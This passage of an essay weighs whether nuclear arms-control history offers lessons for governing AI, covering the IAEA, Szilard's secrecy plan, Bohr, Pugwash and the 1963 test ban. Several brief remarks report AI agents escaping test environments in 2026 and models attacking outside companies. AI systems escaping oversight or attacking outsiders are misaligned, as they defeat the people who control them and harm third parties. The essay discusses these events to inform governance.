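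The other difference is who builds the technology. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop also stressed this contrast and concluded that AI needs new frameworks (FAS, 2026). Chesterman adds that international organisations such as the UN are poorly suited to direct participation by private companies and often strongly oppose it.

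Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* He finds it absurd to leave a technology almost unregulated when the people who sell it compare it to nuclear weapons.

Private ownership is probably less of an obstacle than the critics think. Safeguards agreements bind governments, which then bind the companies that run nuclear plants. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched the gates of a privately owned missile plant in Utah for 13 years.

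An "IAEA for AI" would work only if each government could give orders to its AI companies. IAEA inspectors check the accounts that each country must keep of its own nuclear material. The United States keeps no such accounts for AI, so an international inspector would have little to verify there. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first.

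### Who would act on the findings?

Wasil supports international agreements on AI, but he warns that inspectors cannot enforce them. His main example is Iran, which secretly started an illegal nuclear programme around 2000. After Iranian dissidents exposed it, the IAEA inspected, found a violation and reported Iran to the Security Council. Sanctions and negotiations followed. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran cut back its programme and accepted extensive inspections. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, which badly weakened the deal.

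The case looks worse now than when Wasil wrote about it in 2024. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer confirm where Iran's highly enriched uranium was. Daalder writes that by the summer of 2026 the United States was fighting a war to stop Iran from building a bomb.

Wasil's other examples come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which can send inspectors to a member country at 12 hours' notice. It found that Syria had violated the chemical weapons treaty and suspended some of the country's rights in 2021, but Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States accused Russian troops of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the organisation did not open an official investigation.

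Brundage wrote his essay during the bombing of Iran, and he accepts most of this. Hardly anyone had doubted the IAEA's main findings, but the findings did not prevent the attack. He still thinks an AI agency may become necessary, even though it could not resolve every crisis, because companies and countries would feel less pressure to abandon caution if they knew that everyone was meeting basic safety standards.

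He also describes a “last mile” that is hard to inspect. Inspectors can see a large enrichment plant, but they can't easily tell whether a government has decided to build a bomb. In AI, an agency might track the ten largest data centres but not the thousandth. It might not notice that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up automated research. Negotiators designed the Iran deal so that the country would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb. Brundage thinks the equivalent period in AI could be months, hours or even seconds.

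He hopes AI systems could become fast and trustworthy auditors. They might speed up audits, but a government would have to trust whoever built and trained them, and they could have the same faults as the systems they were checking.

A more basic difficulty is that the IAEA hardly constrains the most powerful countries. As recognised nuclear powers, the United States and China accept only the inspections they choose. An AI agency that worked the same way would inspect Germany and Brazil closely and leave the two leading AI countries largely alone. If the aim is to slow a race between the United States and China, the treaties under which the Americans and Soviets inspected each other are a better model. Rim Country Gazette's *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna of California has called for an AI treaty of this kind, with inspections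 between countries.

Klyman and Piliero propose that the two countries begin by sharing safety technology. The United States shared with the Soviet Union the idea of coded locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because each side was safer if the other had them too. No one has yet found a similar device for AI.

### How well did the nuclear system work?

Some of the critics disagree about the IAEA's record. Afina and Lewis call its safeguards extraordinarily successful, apart from the failure in Iraq, and say the agency helped reverse violations everywhere except North Korea. The Foreign Affairs essay gives the agency much less credit.

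In 1963 President Kennedy predicted there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, but there are only nine today. According to the essay, pressure from the superpowers and the cost of a bomb often did more to keep the number low than international institutions did. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their early programmes because the United States threatened to withdraw military support and offered protection and trade in return. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. Argentina and Brazil changed course when they became democracies. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid ended. Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes of Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to have a bomb and got one. Even China and France, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised as nuclear powers, joined it only in 1992.

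Inspection may still have helped, because a superpower can only put pressure on a programme it knows about, and we can't tell how many countries would have built bombs if they couldn't check that their neighbours weren't building them. But an AI agency would probably lack some of the help that the IAEA had. The United States could threaten to stop defending Taiwan, but it has no such hold over China. The cost of a nuclear programme put off Sweden and Switzerland, whereas companies spend enormous sums on AI because they expect to make money from it.

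The essay also argues that AI's components are harder to track than nuclear material, that private companies develop AI faster than governments can regulate it, and that it is spreading into almost every industry. It adds that this year's escapes from test environments are unlikely to produce lasting political pressure, since they were remote from most people's lives and did no large-scale damage.

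### Must countries agree on the danger first?

Horowitz and Kahn, Afina and Lewis, and the Foreign Affairs essay all argue that nuclear control depended on a widely shared fear of the bomb. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, thinks states need to agree that a threat is credible, and on what it consists of, before they will act together. He wrote that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk and thought that talk of one distracted people from present harms.

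The evidence has become stronger since these articles appeared in June 2023, though experts still disagree about extinction. Countries may not have to settle that question. Brundage points out that almost nobody wants AI systems to escape control or to make biological weapons easy to build, and he thinks governments could agree on minimum standards against both. China's safety framework of September 2026 also treats loss of control as a risk. This is a narrower basis for agreement than the fear of nuclear war, but it might be enough for rules on testing and reporting, though not for a halt to training.

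The critics also propose other models. Afina and Lewis favour a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which would require risk assessments and let companies release products in stages. Internationally, they would prefer a scientific body like the UN's climate panel. Horowitz and Kahn also name the FDA, and the international organisations that set standards for aviation and telecommunications. They think work on an “IAEA for AI” takes time away from these more practical solutions.

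Some of these alternatives are stricter than they sound. The FDA can keep a drug off the American market, whereas the IAEA cannot keep anything off a market. In aviation, as Ho and colleagues note, countries can refuse flights from places that fail to meet the international standards. But both systems control access to a market, so they would do little about a model that a company keeps for its own research, or about agents that escape during a test, as OpenAI's did.

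Klyman and Piliero prefer regulating behaviour, because countries can limit what they do with a technology even when they can't stop it from spreading. Their examples include the agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres at sea. A similar rule could require notice of AI incidents or of very large training runs. They also cite the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. That example is less encouraging than they suggest, since by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge, and there was no neutral body to determine whether it had.

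The critics have shown that a copy of the IAEA would not stop capable AI from spreading. An agency with a narrower task could probably work if the US and Chinese governments both wanted it. It could, for example, monitor the largest data centres and confirm that their operators had carried out agreed tests.

### What exists so far

The United Nations has created two bodies for AI, but neither has the power to inspect. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others. The panel is to publish a yearly assessment of the evidence without prescribing policies. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The United States objected when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. The panel closely resembles the first of Ho and colleagues'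 four institutions and the climate-style body that Afina and Lewis wanted.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, and Xi promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. Its stated purpose is to coordinate rules and help more countries benefit from AI, especially developing ones. This resembles the IAEA's work promoting nuclear technology, which gave countries a reason to accept its inspections, but China has not proposed inspections for AI alongside the new organisation.

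The United States and China have also begun to talk directly. On 25 September 2026, after Xi's visit to the White House, the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a “Super Intelligence Dialogue”. The Chinese statement the next day called the dialogue the “China-U.S. AI Dialogue”, Reuters reported. The next exchange was due by November. The announcements provided for talks and warnings, but not for limits on AI that either side would have to verify.

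An incident channel may be the easiest part of the IAEA to copy. Wasil describes how the agency's emergency centre passes on information in a nuclear crisis and lets countries ask for help. After the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention requiring early notice of accidents that could affect other countries. They could agree quickly because the convention didn't give any country's inspectors access to another country's plants.

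An AI channel will depend on what companies notice and tell their governments. Daalder recounts that Anthropic discovered its models' attacks on outside companies only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic checked its own logs.

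## Are 1945 to 1950 the right years to compare?

When the atomic scientists began their campaign, the bomb already existed, and by 1950 they had failed to win international control. Comparing AI only with those years therefore means comparing it with a proven danger and a failed campaign. Earlier, between 1939 and 1945, a few physicists tried to limit the danger before anyone had built a bomb, which is closer to the position of people who warn about superintelligence. Later, between 1955 and 1963, scientists asked governments for much less than in 1946 and got part of it.

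### Szilard's plan for secrecy

Leo Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists suspected him of wanting to make money from the patent. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the version he then had in mind. Weart (1976) reconstructed these events from private papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret*.

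The discovery of fission in December 1938 made a chain reaction much more plausible. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University in New York, to keep his work on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, by which he meant about ten per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying, he would get excited. Szilard, who tells this story in his "Reminiscences" (in *The Intellectual Migration*), says that both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant taking precautions. AI researchers who put the chance of extinction at 5 or 10 per cent disagree in much the same way about what caution requires.

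On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris about the danger and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. Weeks passed without a cable, and a letter from Fermi, written two days after Szilard's, didn't mention secrecy. In March Joliot-Curie's team published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which can split more uranium. The Columbia physicists had found the same. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, quotes Szilard's recollection that on the night of the Columbia discovery he had little doubt that the world "was headed for grief".

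After German troops occupied Prague on 15 March, Szilard and his friends worked out a proper plan. On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled the terms to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results in manuscript. Two leading British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

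Joliot-Curie refused within about a week, partly because he believed in open science. He also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact when, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting it. If his team published second, it might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He expected copies of the papers to reach Germany regardless, and an inaccurate news report had convinced the team that Americans had already announced the discovery. On 22 April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. The paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and it may have done the same in the Soviet Union.

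Weart thinks the plan nearly succeeded. That seems generous, because it might have gained only a few months. Once they knew about fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and J. Robert Oppenheimer independently thought of the chain reaction within about a week of each other.

Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite would work in a reactor. Szilard asked them not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague took Szilard's side. German physicists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that carbon was unsuitable and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that, unknown to Turner, described the easiest route to a bomb. That June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee to vet American papers on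 fission, and within weeks it controlled what physicists there could publish about it. The government took no part, but France was falling to the Germans, and Ernest Lawrence wrote to Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

### What Grace and Ord conclude

Katja Grace, who later led the big surveys of AI researchers, studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. She wanted to know whether he had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions, which nobody had separately vetted. She judged that several of his predictions were right and important. His patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. His later secrecy efforts probably slowed the German project, but this may have made little difference, because the Germans fell far behind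 for other reasons. His approach to Roosevelt led to a government committee, but the committee doesn't seem to be why the American programme later sped up.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, thinks suppressing the graphite result probably forced the Germans to depend on heavy water. But he adds that Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in a prominent journal, and the Germans apparently didn't notice. So even Szilard's greatest success may have hidden something the Germans would have missed anyway.

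Ord draws his main lesson for AI from Soviet spying. He estimates that even a developer with security as tight as Los Alamos's would lose its key ideas to rivals in about two months to two years. A company that built powerful AI first and left the safety work until the end would then have almost no time for it. He concedes that the Soviets had unusual advantages, such as many communist sympathisers in the West. The estimate fits the short leads in AI today, though rivals can also learn from published research.

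He credits the scientists with significant foresight and some notable successes, "but not obviously creating good effects overall". He thinks they were reasonable to race Germany for the bomb, given what they knew at the time. But spies passed their technical work to the Soviet Union, which helped it build its own bomb sooner.

A secrecy pact for AI would come too late, because the basic methods are already public. Szilard's pact needed the agreement of only a few laboratories, and it failed because one refused.

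### Bohr's appeals

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943. He wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin that the bomb project existed and invite him to discuss control, but he did not propose giving the Soviets the design. He expected the Soviet Union to learn about the bomb sooner or later and thought Stalin would be less suspicious if his allies told him before it was ready.

Bohr saw Churchill on 16 May 1944. Churchill spent much of the meeting arguing with his science adviser, Lindemann, whom Szilard had written to in 1935. Roosevelt received Bohr warmly on 26 August and seemed to agree with him. But in September Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note in which they rejected telling the world about the project and asked for steps to ensure that Bohr leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians.

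Ord writes that Bohr persuaded Roosevelt to support his idea before Churchill blocked it. The September note suggests that Roosevelt was never fully persuaded. Ord also argues that the plan had little downside, because Soviet spies were already reporting on the project. They were, but that also means Bohr's news would not have surprised Stalin. The offer might still have made him trust his allies a little more. Most historians of Soviet policy doubt that he would have given up his own bomb in return, so the plan carried little risk and was worth trying, but it would probably have failed.

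In the spring of 1945 Szilard tried to see Roosevelt as well, again with a letter from Einstein. According to the CERN Courier, he undoubtedly knew of Bohr's meetings. Roosevelt died on 12 April, before they could meet. Unlike AI researchers, Bohr and Szilard could not appeal to the public, because the whole subject was secret.

### Fallout and a smaller demand

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini. The explosion was three times as large as the 5 megatons its designers expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add nothing to it. Ord cites this error as a reason not to be too confident in the wartime calculation that an atomic bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. Radioactive ash from the test fell on a Japanese fishing boat. All 23 crew members became ill, and one died that September.

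In July 1955 Bertrand Russell released a manifesto that Einstein had signed a few days before his death. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and it called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet. The eleven signatories included Joseph Rotblat, the American chemist Linus Pauling and Joliot-Curie, by then a prominent communist. Russell, who had been prepared to threaten the Soviet Union with war in 1946, had written a warning that people in both camps could sign.

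The meeting took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for it. Szilard, Weisskopf, Rotblat and Eugene Rabinowitch were among the 22 participants, and one scientist came from China. The three Soviet participants included Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who in 1946 had dismissed the proposed atomic authority as probably American. Pugwash became a regular series of conferences where participants spoke for themselves rather than for their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are much more like these conferences than like anything the atomic scientists managed in the 1940s.

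Pauling, who had served on Einstein's Emergency Committee, drafted a petition in May 1957 with the biologist Barry Commoner and Edward Condon, the physicist Congress had investigated. It called for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. Pauling presented it to the United Nations in January 1958 with 9,235 scientists' signatures, and later additions brought the total to just over 11,000. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had helped him collect signatures, and he refused to give them.

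The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. On 10 October, the day the treaty took effect, Pauling learned that he had won the Nobel Peace Prize.

### Why the test ban succeeded

Campaigners could measure fallout. Volunteers in St Louis, for example, collected baby teeth to track how much strontium 90 children had absorbed, so the public could see that fallout was reaching them. The damage to health was much harder to measure. Pauling expected many deaths and birth defects, while Edward Teller called the danger negligible, and both could cite scientists who agreed with them. Nobody has a comparable measure of how close AI systems are to escaping human control, though campaigners could at least count the incidents of 2026.

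The demand was also more modest than the one made in 1946, because no government had to give up any bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

The ability to detect tests from abroad seems to have mattered even more. In 1958 experts from both blocs agreed in Geneva that a network of about 180 stations could detect most nuclear explosions. New data soon showed that small underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than they had thought. The Americans therefore wanted inspections on Soviet soil. By 1963 they were asking for at least seven a year, while Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered no more than three. The negotiators banned the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory and left out those that would have required inspectors. This is good evidence that detection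 mattered, although the exemption also suited the weapons laboratories.

The evidence that contact with Soviet scientists helped is weaker. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic stations that would record earthquakes and explosions without inspectors. In December Khrushchev took up the idea, but it did not lead to a full test ban. The meetings were possible only because Stalin had died in 1953 and his successors let scientists travel.

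Other causes had little to do with scientists. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders. Both countries had just finished large series of tests, so they gave up less by accepting a ban. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, and President Kennedy hoped to make it harder for China to get a bomb. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, had called for a halt to testing as early as 1954, and in 1961 tens of thousands of American women had marched against it. The scientists probably deserve much of the credit for making fallout a political issue, but much less for the agreement in 1963.

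The treaty also removed the most visible harm while the arms race went on, and public interest in nuclear weapons soon dropped. A similar AI rule might stop agents from escaping during tests but leave companies free to build ever more capable ones. That would be a gain, but it would not address what Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio fear most.

### Experts inside the arms establishment

After 1955 more scientists worked on arms control as official advisers. The Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson argues in his book *Strange Stability* that many of them served the institutions they claimed to restrain, whereas the usual account describes them as independent experts who restrained the military.

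The book's title refers to strategic stability, a condition in which neither side would strike first, even in a crisis, because each knows that the other could still retaliate. The usual way to achieve this was to put missiles in hardened silos and submarines. Wilson says in the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025) that strategists wanted to protect these weapons before they had the theory, and often used it to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. The experts, many of whom had ties to weapons contractors, consistently recommended more research and development. They dismissed disarmament as impossible to verify and dangerous if one side rearmed first.

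*Strange Stability* (Matias 2026), an essay about the book, retells Wilson's story of Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, two physicists who became famous as critics of missile defence through an article in Scientific American. According to Wilson, their first draft supported missile defence, and the magazine's editors helped turn the draft into an argument against it. Both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time, but later activists who took them as models did not know this.

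Wilson's account fits the test ban quite well. American military leaders accepted the treaty on condition that underground testing continued and the weapons laboratories stayed strong. But his evidence does not show that disarmament was achievable. Experts with contracts had a reason to call it impossible to verify, but verification had already been a problem in the talks of 1946, before most of these men became advisers. The experts may also have mattered less than their admirers or Wilson suppose, in which case they also bear less of the blame. *Strange Stability* (2026), ThinkTankWeekly's summary of an article in Foreign Affairs, reports that they influenced nuclear decisions less than people commonly believe.

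Some scientists tried to influence politics from outside. In 1962, Szilard founded the Council for a Livable World, which raised money for Senate candidates who supported arms control, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Living Legacy of Council Founder Leo Szilard* (2015).

Wilson has a hunch that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential experts of this kind. Matias thinks companies can use words such as "safety" and "alignment" as flexibly as strategists used "stability", and he suspects that well-funded people who warn of apocalypse want the job security that the Cold War gave physicists. He admits that his own call for independent evaluators is also an argument about who gets paid. Anyone can now find out that Dario Amodei owns shares in Anthropic, whereas Wilson had to search archives for the physicists' contracts. Disclosure makes it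 easier to allow for an expert's interests, but it doesn't make the expert independent.

### What one case can teach

None of these periods matches AI in every respect. The years from 1945 to 1950 are the best match for the public campaign and the demand for a world authority. But the present also resembles 1939, because the most feared form of the technology does not exist, and the Pugwash period, because scientists from rival countries already meet. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of the field, Hatz (2025) found that early studies often examined the 1940s, while more recent ones frequently turn to later treaties, inspections and the regulation of power stations. She suggests that AI may be changing so fast that the most relevant comparison shifts before researchers can finish their work.

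Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles and reports that drew on nuclear history to advise on AI. She read the titles, abstracts and introductions, followed up references and ended up with 43 works. They deal with four problems:

1. how societies first try to govern a new and powerful technology;
2. international security and strategy;
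3. international institutions and agreements;
4. safety regulation within a country.

The last group is the least familiar and the most optimistic. It includes proposals to copy the rules on who pays for a nuclear accident, and to make developers show in advance that they have kept a risk below a fixed limit.

Hatz finds three uses of the analogy that don't require AI and nuclear technology to be alike. The first is to provide concepts. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. The second is to warn against approaches that failed, such as the Baruch Plan. The third is to make bold proposals respectable by pointing out that governments once took equally bold ones seriously.

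On this view, differences between the cases can be as instructive as similarities, because they can show why a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. Under the test ban, for example, each side could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far outside the other's borders. Outsiders can spot a large data centre by its power use, but they cannot tell what its chips are computing. A similar ban for AI would need a way to detect that.

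However, Hatz's method makes a favourable result more likely. She excluded works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or that made no recommendations for AI, so a work concluding that nuclear history has nothing to teach about AI was unlikely to be included. She does discuss critics who hold that view, but we cannot use the 43 works to estimate how often people look for lessons and find none.

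Learning from a difference also requires knowing why a policy succeeded or failed, and one case is rarely enough to show that. Ord points out that we cannot rerun history with one thing changed. Comparisons with other technologies can help a little. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked biologists to stop certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. AI Impacts reports that they complied despite disagreeing about the risk. A conference at Asilomar in California then replaced the halt with safety guidelines, and the main American funder of medical research made following them a condition of its grants. Szilard's failure in 1939 therefore does not prove that scientists can never restrain themselves without a war. But Berg had the support of the National Academy of Sciences and soon had a funder to enforce the rules, while AI companies have no such funder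 because they raise their own money.

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, is more cautious than Hatz. She considers it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought they could not stop it. Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" plan was also a way to claim leadership and draw attention away from the atom's military uses. The safeguards that followed were the ones governments would accept, although more reliable ones were available. She concludes that history offers lessons but not a detailed plan to follow.

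Politicians often want a blueprint, and a well-known name gives them one without the qualifications. The commission that called for a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024 borrowed the project's scale and urgency. Hatz sees it as an advantage that nuclear history makes bold proposals respectable, but it can do this for a crash programme as easily as for a world authority. She responds that scholars should keep examining the analogy because policymakers already use it. That is a good reason to continue, since politicians would keep citing the Manhattan Project anyway. But while scholars can point out where a comparison fails, they have little control over which part of the history a government copies.
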